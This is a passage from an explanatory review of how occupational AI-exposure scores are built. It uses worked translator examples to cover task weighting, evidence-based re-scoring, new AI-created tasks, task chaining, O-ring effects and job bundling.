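Bouquet and Sheffi tested a milder version of this problem. When they assumed that non-routine tasks take twice as long as routine ones, their original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the new ones. When they assumed five times as long, the figure fell to 56%. They think durations are unlikely to differ by more than ten to one, but translating a chapter could easily take more than ten times as long as sending a message.

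They also have some evidence that their shares capture something real. By their measure, workers in occupations concentrated on fewer tasks earn more, by about 6% for each standard deviation of concentration, after accounting for how routine the work is. The pattern doesn't appear with importance ratings or the two-to-one weights. Wages depend on many other things, so this is only indirect support.

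Even accurate hours would go out of date once workers started using AI, because of how exposure is defined. If "Translate manuals" is E1 and the translator starts using AI, the 1,040 hours fall to 520 or fewer. Unless the translator takes on more work, translating drops from 59% of the job to 42% or less, and every other task's share rises. The old weights then overstate the importance of translating, the task the raters labelled correctly.

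To use the scores outside the United States, researchers also have to match US occupations to a different classification. A study of chatbot adoption in Denmark, cited by Lund and colleagues, had to leave out occupations without a clean match.

### Giving the raters evidence

Several researchers have tried to improve the scores while keeping O*NET's list. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argue that a language model shouldn't rate tasks from memory alone. When a model had no evidence to work from, changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, changed more than 20% of the labels.

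Their alternative, published in May 2026, retrieves passages relevant to each task from about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts. The model also receives O*NET's information on working conditions, such as how much the job depends on talking face to face. It then labels the task using a version of the 2023 rubric updated for AI agents that can browse the web and use office software. Some tasks that needed special software in 2023 therefore now count as directly exposed.

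With this evidence, changing the temperature altered fewer than 1.6% of the labels. Five people also compared the old and new labels in 200 cases where the evidence had changed the label. The majority preferred the new label in 70% of cases and the old one in 24%. However, the five were authors or members of their research group, and they agreed with one another only moderately, which weakens this support. Stable labels can also be wrong, since a model that reads the same misleading articles each time will probably repeat its mistake.

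### An index that anyone can recompute

In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (November 2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi released an open index built on this approach. It uses ratings from seven models that anyone can download and run, and weights the tasks by Bouquet and Sheffi's shares. One version is a plain average of the seven models' ratings, and the other adjusts the models' weights to fit usage logs from Anthropic's Claude. A scheduled program can update the ratings as new articles appear, and it keeps earlier releases for comparison.

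The researchers also varied the half credit that β gives to tasks needing extra software or image capabilities. A credit of 0 corresponds to α, and a credit of 1 to ζ. The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations that score above 50%:

| Credit | 2023 scores | New index, plain average | New index, fitted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
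| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 labels, the choice of credit alone changes the count by a factor of more than 13. The new index is less sensitive because its models assign only 12% to 24% of tasks to the classes that need extra software or images, compared with 41% in 2023. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no evidence about AI can determine the right credit, since it depends on how much a future possibility should count today. They recommend that anyone publishing an index for policy use report results for several credit values.

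Some occupations' scores changed a lot. In the version fitted to Claude usage, paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and general pediatricians fell from 0.48 in 2023 to 0.05. The two drops seem sensible for jobs that require being physically present, but the labels still lack independent validation. Mouchel and colleagues ran some human checks on hand-picked tasks during development, but they don't count the results as evidence. They suggest asking people with experience in each occupation to label a random sample of disputed tasks.

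The evidence also had less effect than the May paper might suggest. The November study compared ratings made with and without a package of retrieved passages, working conditions and step-by-step instructions. In the plain average, the package cut the number of workers in occupations above 50% from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. It mostly lowered the scores and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. Because the researchers tested the parts only as a package, they can't tell which one was responsible.

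The step-by-step instructions partly address Eloundou and colleagues' worry about tasks within tasks. Each model must split a task into two to five parts and base its label on the part that takes up most of the time. This prevents a small piece of easy drafting from making a whole task look exposed, but it also means the index can class a task as unexposed when people do it as hybrid work, using AI for the paperwork and doing the rest by hand. Of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use in the researchers' sample, 159 had a plain average low enough to fall into E0, the unexposed category, and 304 did in the fitted version, although all seven models agreed on E0 for only 46. Most of the tasks that fell into E0 included some drafting or documentation within work that was slow for other reasons.

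These repairs address real faults in the 2023 scores. Retrieved evidence makes the labels more stable and easier to inspect, using several models reduces dependence on any one, and regular updates keep the ratings closer to what AI can currently do. Better task shares can stop minor tasks from counting as much as major ones. Lund and colleagues also review other approaches, including measures that track AI's progress over time and combinations of published indices. Most of these still take their tasks from an existing list.

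Re-scoring can't fix the task list. When a new article about machine translation appears, the November program can rate "Translate manuals" again, but it can't add a row for correcting machine drafts or combine two tasks that translators now do in one pass.

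## Work that AI creates and the list does not contain

Some of the tasks missing from O*NET exist only because of AI. A score that leaves them out overstates how much time AI saves, because these tasks take up some of the time that AI frees.

### Displacement and reinstatement

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) centres on two opposing effects of technology on the demand for labour. The first is displacement, in which automation moves existing tasks from people to machines, and the second is reinstatement, in which new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

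In a simple version of the model, production takes a range of tasks along a line from N − 1 to N. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest. If every task accounts for an equal share of spending, labour's share of income is the length of the stretch that people do:

labour share = N − I

Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.4, so machines do 40% of the tasks and workers receive 60% of income. If machines take over another tenth of the tasks, I rises to 0.5 and labour's share falls to 50%. If new work for people then replaces the oldest tenth of the tasks, N rises to 1.1 and labour's share returns to 60%.

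An exposure score roughly estimates how far automation could extend into existing tasks. It can't measure the creation of new tasks, because it is based on a fixed list. The same high score is therefore compatible with falling, stable or rising demand for labour.

New tasks may not always make up for lost ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both effects from industry data and found that over the previous three decades displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened. Together with slower productivity growth, these changes accounted for slower employment growth.

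### A 40-hour week

Suppose a translator works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them on tasks that AI can do in half the time. Weighted by hours, the translator's exposure score is 0.5. Using AI also adds six hours a week of writing instructions, checking output, and maintaining the glossaries and settings the system relies on.

| | Hours before AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20 | 10 |
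| Other tasks | 20 | 20 |
| Instructing, checking and maintaining the AI | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 36 |

The net saving is 20 × 0.5 − 6 = 4 hours, or 10% of the week instead of 25%. The score is 0.5 both before and after the translator adopts AI, and it would still be 0.5 if the extra work took ten hours and cancelled the saving.

A careful rater could avoid part of this error, because the 50% test already counts the time needed to check a draft. If three of the six hours are spent checking individual drafts, the exposed tasks take 13 hours. That is a saving of only 35%, so as a group they fail the test. But the other three hours, spent on glossaries and settings that every job shares, don't belong to any task on the list, so even a careful rater can't include them.

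### New job titles in the census

The longest record of new work in the United States comes from job titles. Census respondents describe their occupation in their own words, and Census Bureau staff match each answer to an index of about 35,000 titles, grouped into a few hundred occupations. When staff keep seeing a title that fits no existing entry, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add.

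Autor, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive editions of this index from 1930 to 2018. They matched the titles with software, then removed by hand any that were only reworded. "Software applications developer" didn't count as new, for example, because the index already had "Software developer". They kept a title if it plausibly added a specialization, a tool or method, or a professional or educational requirement.

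"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that roughly 60% of US workers in 2018 had job titles that were not in the Census Bureau's 1940 index of occupations. The share was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers. These figures are approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. They rest on the assumption that if a tenth of an occupation's titles are new, a tenth of its workers hold them.

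New work is slow to enter the index. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventor in the next one, but "Airplane designer" did not appear in the index until 1950. The Census Bureau also doesn't systematically remove titles that have died out, so researchers can't use the index to measure obsolete work. The index therefore covers additions but not losses, the opposite of an exposure score.

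Autor and his co-authors also used patents to study the causes of new work. They classed a patent as augmenting an occupation if its text resembled the occupation's job titles, which indicate what the occupation produces, and as automating it if the text resembled descriptions of the workers' tasks. New titles tended to appear in occupations with many augmenting patents, while automating patents did not predict them. However, occupations with many augmenting patents often had many automating ones too, and the correlation between the two was 0.74 for 1980 to 2018. If AI follows this pattern, a fixed list will omit the most new work in some of the occupations with the highest exposure scores.

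### How new work differs from more of the same work

A translation agency that hires another translator adds more of an existing kind of work, but hiring its first specialist in testing translation systems creates a new kind. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, argue that new work differs because it requires expertise that few people have yet, so it should pay more.

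This time the researchers had access to confidential census survey responses from 2011 to 2023, including the occupations people had written in, so they could count the people in new work directly. They found that 18.3% of workers held titles introduced since 1970. The older method, which assumes that workers are spread evenly across titles, gives about one in three. The 60% figure for titles introduced since 1940 may be too high because it relies on the same assumption, although the assumption is probably safer for titles that have had decades to spread.

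People with new job titles earned about 17% more than other workers, mostly because new titles are concentrated in well-paid occupations. Among people with similar characteristics in the same occupation, industry and county, the premium was 1.8%. It was nearly 4% for titles linked to new technology, such as database administrator, and 1% for other titles, such as drama therapist.

The premium was also larger for more recent titles. The table shows it in log points, which are close to percentages at this size:

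| When the title entered the index | All new titles | Linked to technology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | About 0 | −1.3 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |

This is consistent with new expertise being scarce at first and then spreading. The researchers can't tell how much of the decline comes from more people learning the skills and how much from falling demand for them. People who take up new work might have earned more anyway, but records linking the same people in 1940 and 1950 make this less likely to be the whole explanation. People who did new work in 1940 earned about 1% more in 1950 than similar workers, even after accounting for whether they were doing new work in 1950.

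Demand and policy create new work, as technology does. The researchers found more new work in 1950 in counties where the US government had financed large factories during the Second World War, though the difference was just 0.35 percentage points. A rating of what AI can do therefore probably won't show which new jobs will appear. In their 2025 review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues knew of no academic work that had tried to predict new occupations systematically.

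This evidence is mainly a precedent for AI. The index was last updated in 2018, so it has no titles that arose after ChatGPT. New work also enters the index only once people describe it as a different job. A translator who now spends half the week correcting machine drafts will probably still write "translator" on the form.

### New tasks because of chatbots

Finding new tasks inside existing jobs requires asking the people who do those jobs. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, across 11 occupations that included teachers, legal professionals, software developers and office clerks. They asked the workers directly whether AI chatbots had created new work for them and what any new tasks were. The TaskNet interviews, which found 79 tasks missing from O*NET, did not include a direct question about the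 cause.

In workplaces where employers did not encourage chatbots, provide them, or offer training, 8% of chatbot users said they had taken on entirely new tasks, and about 5% said they were doing more of the same tasks. Where employers actively promoted chatbots, about 17% of users reported new tasks. Only about 41% of workers in the first group of workplaces had ever used a chatbot at work, so users who reported new tasks made up roughly 3% of all workers there.

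Humlum and Vestergaard sorted the new AI-related tasks into categories, which fall into three broad kinds. The approximate shares add up to slightly more than 100%:

| Kind of task | Share of new AI-related tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generating content, including ideas, drafts and data analysis | 42% | Marketing staff prompting a chatbot for product descriptions and refining the results |
| Reviewing quality, and ethics and compliance | 35% | Teachers detecting homework written by AI |
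| Integrating AI into the workplace | 26% | Legal professionals writing rules for their organization's use of AI |

Between 53% and 91% of the new tasks that workers described were directly about AI, depending on the occupation. Some of the others may be work that people took on with the time they had saved, since 85% of users said they had put saved time into other tasks.

Chatbots also created new work for 4% of people who had never used one. Among teachers who were non-users, the figure was 10%, and their new work was mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. Such a teacher counts as a non-adopter and does not appear in any usage log. Raters might also class marking homework as exposed because AI could speed it up, even though AI has made this teacher's marking slower.

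The survey counts workers with new tasks but doesn't report how many hours those tasks take, so it can't provide a real figure to replace the six hours in the translator's week. It also covers only occupations in which raters had judged at least one O*NET task directly exposed to language models, so it would miss any new work in other occupations.

Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no average effect of chatbot use on either, and could rule out changes larger than 2%. The same was true of workers with new AI-related tasks. This seems at odds with the wage premium for new job titles in the United States. Two years may be too short for pay to respond, or many of these tasks may not require scarce expertise. A marketing writer who reviews a chatbot's draft mostly uses skills that marketing writers already had, while a database administrator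 in the 1980s had to learn things that few other people knew.

### Workers and tasks with no entry

Some of the work that AI has created has no occupation of its own in O*NET. Lund and colleagues point out that it has no separate category for data workers, who do jobs such as labelling the examples that AI systems learn from. Many of them live in poorer countries, which a database of American jobs doesn't cover. Those in the United States fall under some broader heading. So nobody can calculate an exposure score for data work itself, even though AI might take over parts of it too.

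New occupations can wait years for a category. The government began reviewing the 2018 SOC, the classification behind O*NET, in June 2024 and expects to announce the final version in 2027, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*. Federal agencies will start using it in 2028, so an occupation that emerged in 2019 will have waited nine years for a code, if it gets one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking The Future Of Work by Updating Federal Job Classifications* criticizes the SOC for leaving out emerging roles in energy as well as technology.

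The closest match for AI researchers in O*NET is Computer and Information Research Scientists, an occupation with 15 very general tasks. One is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost everything an AI researcher does. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories. These tasks include watching a training run, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back on course.

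Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 2, a person does most of the task and reviews everything. At level 3, AI does large parts under close direction. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. A task could move from 2 to 4 without changing its label under the 50% test, so this scale is much better suited to hybrid work.

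The ratings are the staff's own judgements, though, and the tasks come from a literature review and brainstorming. Many of the sixty tasks are existing work described in finer detail, so the length of the list is a poor measure of how much work is new. A detailed list can also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarize results, which may become unnecessary if AI systems do the research and share their findings in some other way. If future AI research looks nothing like today's, a list based on what people do now could miss most of it.

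### Old work renamed, or work that won't last

Sceptics can object that much of this work isn't new. People recommended wine in restaurants long before "Sommelier" entered the census index in 2010. The index requires a job to be common as well as distinct, so some of its new titles are old specialities that grew. Removing reworded titles, as Autor and his co-authors did, doesn't remove these specialities.

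The objection is stronger against the Danish figures. Marketing staff wrote product descriptions before they had chatbots, and prompting a chatbot for one is arguably the same task with a different tool. Excluding the whole category of generating content leaves about three-fifths of the new AI-related tasks. Applying that fraction to the shares of users with new tasks would reduce them from 8% to about 5%, and from 17% to about 10%. This adjustment is rough because the category figures are based on tasks rather than workers, but it still leaves a substantial amount of new work.

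Even if prompting for product descriptions is just a new way of writing them, a task O*NET already lists, that task probably takes a different amount of time now, so its old weight is no longer accurate.

Another objection is that the new work is real but temporary. Better models make fewer mistakes and work with simpler instructions. If the translator's six extra hours a week fell to two, the net saving would rise from four hours to eight, close to the ten expected from the ratings alone. On this view, the fixed list is wrong now but will become more accurate as AI improves. Humlum and Vestergaard think the large share of integration tasks probably reflects an early phase.

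That is plausible for setting up tools and correcting simple errors. It is less convincing for work that doesn't depend on how many mistakes the model makes. Better models will make AI-written homework harder to detect, so teachers may have to spend more time checking for it or redesign their assignments. Compliance work depends on laws and employers' rules, and a client may insist that a named translator approve every page even if the system rarely makes errors.

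Temporary tasks can also replace one another. A translator may stop correcting wrong terms and start testing each new version of the system before using it on a client's manuals. Each task would last only a year or two, but together they could take several hours every week. There is some precedent in Autor and colleagues' historical data, where people who held new kinds of jobs in 1940 were more likely than similar workers to hold a different, even newer kind by 1950.

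### Telling lasting tasks from passing ones

A single survey can't show whether a new task is temporary or permanent, because both kinds look the same on the day a worker reports them. The most useful evidence would come from repeatedly asking the same people how many hours they spend on each AI-related task. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 2023 and 2024, but they asked about the reorganization of work only in 2024, so their published figures can't show a trend.

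Their data could support a quicker test, because the 2023 survey identifies people who were already using chatbots. If integration is mostly work people do when they start using chatbots, those early users should have reported fewer integration tasks in late 2024 than people who had only just begun. Early users may differ in other ways, though, since someone who enjoys setting up software might both start sooner and keep doing more setup. Comparing people in the same occupation and with the same kind of employer would reduce that problem but not remove it.

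The best test of why people check AI output would follow the same job before and after its AI system improves. Suppose a translation agency switches to a model that makes half as many errors. If its translators then spend about half as long checking each page, the checking was mostly a response to errors and will probably keep shrinking. If the time hardly changes, people are checking for another reason, perhaps legal liability or a client's contract. The agency would have to keep its quality standards constant, since translators might check less simply because they had grown to trust the system.

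Job titles could show which tasks grow into occupations. Autor and his co-authors suggest analysing the titles people write on census forms without waiting for the Census Bureau to update its index. This could reveal new specialities earlier and would show when people stop using a title, which the index can't do. It would still miss lasting tasks that never become anyone's whole job, which may include much of the work of checking and correcting.

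## When AI merges tasks or redraws jobs

Someone who gives work to an AI system has to decide how often to check it. A translator could check after every step, or could let the system look up the terms, settle the unclear passages and draft the page, and then read only the finished translation. The second approach merges three tasks into one. Whether this saves time depends on how the three tasks fit together, which separate ratings of each task can't show.

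Adding up task ratings works only if changing one task doesn't affect how long the others take or how much they are worth. Economists have recently modelled several ways in which it does, some of which make the total too high and others too low.

### One check for several steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a fixed sequence of steps, each of which a person or machine must complete. Their "step" is roughly what O*NET calls a task. They use "task" for whatever a person handles as a single piece of work, so the firm decides how many steps a task contains.

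A worker can do a step by hand in time t^M, or have AI attempt it and spend time t^A per attempt instructing the system and checking the result. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the worker repeats the process until one succeeds, so the expected time with AI is t^A/q. Demirer and colleagues call a step done with AI in this way "augmented".

AI can also do several adjacent steps in a row, with a person checking only the last result. This is a chain, and the unchecked steps inside it are automated. Every step has to succeed for the chain to succeed, so the probabilities multiply:

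expected time for a chain = t^A of the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Suppose translating a page of a manual takes three steps: looking up terms, resolving unclear passages, and drafting. Each step takes the translator 10 minutes by hand. Each AI attempt takes the translator 4 minutes of instructing and checking, whether it covers one step or all three. AI succeeds 90% of the time at looking up terms and at drafting, but only 30% at resolving unclear passages.

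If the translator treats the steps separately, each of the two reliable steps takes 4/0.9 = 4.4 minutes with AI. Unclear passages would take 4/0.3 = 13.3 minutes with AI, so the translator does them by hand in 10. The total is 18.9 minutes. If AI runs all three steps as a single chain, they all succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.243, and the expected time is 4/0.243 = 16.5 minutes. Letting AI attempt the step it is bad at is quicker because doing that step by hand would break up the chain and require a second check.

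Now suppose the translator can settle the unclear passages first. The two reliable steps are then adjacent, and chaining them takes 4/0.81 = 4.9 minutes. Settling the passages adds 10 minutes, for a total of 14.9, which is less than chaining all three steps would take. The translator therefore takes back the weak step, even though the step itself has not changed.

| Arrangement | Unclear passages second | Unclear passages first |
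|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 30 min | 30 min |
| Best method for each step separately | 18.9 min | 18.9 min |
| One chain of all three steps | **16.5 min** | 16.5 min |
| Unclear passages by hand, the other two chained | Not possible | **14.9 min** |

Under the 50% test, the two reliable steps are exposed and the unclear passages aren't, so with equal weights the score is 67% in both orders. But AI does all three steps in one order and only two in the other. Adding up the best time for each step overestimates the total time in both orders. In this model, the sum can never be an underestimate, because a firm can always keep the steps separate if chaining doesn't help.

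The gap between considering steps separately and chaining them can be much larger. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a firm that considered three steps separately would give only one to AI, and the total time would be 35.4 units. Having AI do all three in a chain cuts the total to 15.6. Most of the difference comes from a step that takes 25 units by hand and just as long to instruct the AI and check its output. The firm has no reason to use AI for that step alone, but in a chain nobody has to check the step's output.

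The translator's saving is easier to lose because it depends on the whole page taking no longer to check than one step. If each attempt at the chain took more than about 4.6 minutes instead of 4, separate steps would be quicker. Demirer and colleagues note that checking time could grow with the length of a chain, and that chaining still saves time as long as the extra checking takes less time than the added step would take on its own.

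The model also assumes that the check catches every failure. A translator who sees only a fluent draft may miss a wrong reading of an unclear passage. Some chains may therefore look efficient because errors go unnoticed. Demirer and colleagues also hold the set of steps fixed, so their model can explain how existing work merges but not how new work arises, such as maintaining the system's glossaries.

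Chaining can make the effects of steady AI progress uneven. Another of the paper's examples has an easy step and a hard one, with AI quality measured from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and production takes 14 units of time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does only the easy step, and the total falls to about 10.3. Above that, the firm chains both steps, and the total falls quickly towards 4. If the firm considered the hard step separately, it would leave it to a person until quality reached about 0.95, so someone rating each step on its own would predict the change too late.

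### Testing whether AI use comes in runs

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could do, which ones people used it for, and what order the steps came in. For the first two, they used the human labels behind the 2023 exposure scores and a 2025 release of usage data from Anthropic's Claude. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks into the most reasonable sequence.

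The researchers also used the Process Classification Framework (PCF) from the American Productivity & Quality Center, in which people recorded the steps of business processes such as procurement in the order that practitioners carry them out. It supplied 13,482 steps in 525 groups. The PCF has no information about AI, so the researchers gave each step the labels of the most similar O*NET task. This matching lost a lot of information. Only 4% of the PCF steps ended up labelled as done with AI, compared with 13% of the O*NET tasks.

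| Test | O*NET occupations | PCF processes |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a run of AI steps | 1.45 | 1.16 |
| Increase in the chance of AI use if the step directly before or after uses AI | 4 to 6 percentage points | Not tested |
| Change in AI use when exposed steps are more scattered | No clear effect | 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower |

These runs were short, given a minimum of one step, but longer than those in 1,000 datasets with the steps shuffled at random. The neighbour effect comes from comparing similar tasks in different occupations. Without controls for the type of occupation or activity, it was about 11 points, but roughly half of that arose because some kinds of work use more AI throughout. With those controls, steps two places away made no clear difference.

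For the test of scattering, the researchers counted how many tasks would remain if every run of exposed steps merged into one, and divided by the original number of steps. For m steps, of which k are exposed and form r separate runs, the index is:

fragmentation = (m − k + r) / m

The translator's page scores (3 − 2 + 2)/3 = 1 when the unclear passages come second and (3 − 2 + 1)/3 = 0.67 when they come first. An exposure score uses only k and m. To separate the two influences, the researchers compared workflows with the same share of exposed steps.

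Demirer and colleagues attribute the missing effect in O*NET to the task order, which a language model had to guess. That is reasonable, but the PCF result also has a weakness. Neighbouring steps in a process list often have similar wording, so several may have matched the same O*NET task and received the same label. That could produce runs even if nobody chains steps. The usage data also combine conversations from many people, so they can't show that one person handed over two steps together. The researchers describe all three results only as associations. The evidence fits the model, but it is too indirect to show how much chaining happens.

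### Where one job ends and another begins

Over a longer period, a firm can also change which tasks belong to which job. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a worker's wage depends on all the skills the job requires, and the firm pays that wage even while the worker does easy tasks. A job's cost is therefore the total skill it requires multiplied by the total time it takes. Splitting a job avoids paying for unused skills, but handing work from one worker to another also takes time.

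They illustrate this with a university professor who wipes the board. A cleaner would do it for less, but finding one during a lecture would cost more than the professor's time, so wiping the board remains part of the professor's job.

Their numerical example has three tasks. The first needs 3 units of skill and 1 of time, the second 1 of skill and 2 of time, and the third 2 of skill and 2 of time. A hand-off after the first task takes 3 units of time, and one after the second takes 0.5. The last column below extends the example to a hypothetical case in which AI takes over the first task, the person who checks it needs only 1 unit of skill, and all times stay the same.

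| Jobs | Cost with free hand-offs | Cost with hand-offs | Cost with hand-offs and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate jobs | **9** | 18.5 | **10.5** |
| Tasks 1 and 2 together, task 3 separate | 16 | **18** | 11 |
| Task 1 separate, tasks 2 and 3 together | 15 | 24 | 16 |
| One job | 30 | 30 | 20 |

Before AI, the employer's cheapest option is to give the first two tasks to the same person, because a highly skilled worker would otherwise spend a long time on the hand-off. Once AI reduces the skill that worker needs, the hand-off costs less and the employer splits the job. With other numbers, AI could make jobs broader, since it also reduces how much idle skill an employer pays for in a broad job. Demirer and colleagues don't predict which outcome will be more common.

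*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, finds that automation splits a job when the machine has standardized interfaces, so that anyone can pass work to it. Automation tends to widen a job when running the machine requires knowledge that the jobholder already has. The paper also finds that AI can regroup jobs without automating anything, by reducing how much context people lose when they hand work over. For example, an agency might use AI to write briefing notes and then split each translator's job between two people. An exposure score would probably miss this change because none of the translating would be automated.

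If checking machine drafts became a separate job, part of the translator's exposure score would have to move to an occupation that O*NET doesn't yet list.

### When one weak task limits the rest

Tasks can depend on each other even if nobody merges them. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Doing nine-tenths of such a job well produces less than nine-tenths of the value. Michael Kremer developed this idea in his 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

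Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the O-ring model to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. They assume that output depends on the product of the task qualities, and that when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the time saved on the others.

Suppose a translator divides the day equally among three tasks, and the quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it. Overall quality is the product of the three, 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. A machine then takes over one task and does it at a quality of 1/3, the same as the translator did. The translator can now spend half the day on each of the other two, and overall quality more than doubles, to 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. If the machine takes over a second task at the same quality, overall quality rises to 1/3 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/9. If it takes over the third as well, overall quality falls back to 1/27.

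A simple exposure score would count each of the three tasks equally. In the example, automating the first raises quality by 125%, automating the second raises it by 33%, and automating the third cuts it by two-thirds. A firm would therefore automate only the first two, and the translator's remaining task would be worth more than before. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that scores that add up tasks will overstate displacement when the tasks depend on each other in this way.

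The distribution of exposure within a job can therefore matter as much as its average. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a newsletter article from the Economic Innovation Group, points out that two occupations with the same average exposure may look quite different if it is concentrated in a few tasks in one and spread across the whole job in the other. The article adds that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once automating the entire job is a credible option.

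This argument is weaker if customers don't want better or more work. If an agency's clients are satisfied with their current manuals, the agency may use the saved time to employ fewer translators. Multiplication is also a strong assumption, because a mistranslated safety warning can ruin a manual but an untidy glossary probably won't.

### Jobs that are hard to take apart

Garicano, Li and Wu observe in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks". In their model, a job has two tasks, and the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to separate them. In a strong bundle, the tasks have to stay together, so AI helps the worker with one of them but can't remove it from the job. In a weak bundle, a firm can have the task that AI does well done outside the job. Two jobs whose tasks are equally exposed to AI can therefore have very different prospects.

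Tasks can stay bundled in one job for several reasons. Princeton's summary of a talk by Garicano lists the need to coordinate actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that employers can measure only for the whole job. Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'* quotes the three economists as saying that one person may also have to take legal responsibility for everything.

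Radiology is the usual example. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, yet radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent and sign the reports. The example is not conclusive, because an ageing population needs more scans and would have raised demand for radiologists anyway.

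Two translators can have the same O*NET code, and so the same occupation-level score, even if their jobs differ in how tightly the tasks are bundled. A translator who certifies court documents is responsible for every line, which makes the bundle of tasks strong. A translator of product descriptions for an online shop may have a weak bundle, since the shop can use machine translation and pay someone to check only the doubtful cases.

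A strong task bundle doesn't protect everyone who works on it. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* finds that protecting a bundle can preserve the most expert job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a translator who certifies translations might keep their job while the assistant who prepared first drafts loses theirs.

### Workers with different strengths

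The models so far mostly treat the people in an occupation as interchangeable. In Lukas Freund and Lukas Mann's 2025 model, workers instead differ in how skilled they are at each task, and they choose the occupation that suits them best. When AI takes over some of a job's tasks, the remaining tasks make up more of the job, so a worker can become better or worse suited to it.

Suppose a translator's pay depends on skill at drafting and skill at resolving doubts with engineers, in proportion to how much of the job each makes up. Ana scores 10 at drafting and 4 at resolving doubts, and Ben scores the reverse. AI cuts drafting from 70% of the job to 20%:

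| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8.2 | 5.2 | −37% |
| Ben | 5.8 | 8.8 | +52% |
| Average | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0% |

These numbers are invented, but Freund and Mann's projections for language models show a similar pattern. In highly exposed occupations such as office and administrative work, Freund and Mann expect people who specialize in processing information to leave and to earn less. Average pay in an occupation can therefore hide large gains and losses, and a single score per occupation can't show who will gain or lose. Their projections still use existing exposure ratings, so any errors in those ratings carry over.

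### Why it matters which tasks go

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, ask what remains of a job after machines take over some of its tasks. They assume that each worker must be able to do all of an occupation's remaining tasks. If automation removes the easy tasks, fewer people are qualified for what is left, so wages should rise and employment should fall. If it removes the hardest tasks, more people can do the job, so wages should fall and employment should rise.

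The main example is accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two occupations that computers changed extensively. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost some of their more expert tasks, such as flagging items priced below a government support level, but still did the counting and stocking.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
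|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

A score based on how many routine tasks each occupation had would have predicted similar outcomes for both.

To test the idea across 303 occupations without relying on their own judgement of expertise, Autor and Thompson measured it from the wording of task descriptions. They counted a word as expert if it is rare in ordinary text and tends to appear in one specialized field. They then matched the official task lists of 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had gained or lost.

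Wages and employment moved as predicted. Losing tasks also reduced an occupation's employment, regardless of how much expertise those tasks required. This gives some support to using task counts as a guide to employment, but the counts miss the change in who is qualified for the work.

O*NET's coarser descriptions may make some tasks seem to disappear. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because more productive clerks could meet all the demand for their work. Still, random errors in matching tasks would tend to hide a pattern like this one, so they are unlikely to have created it.

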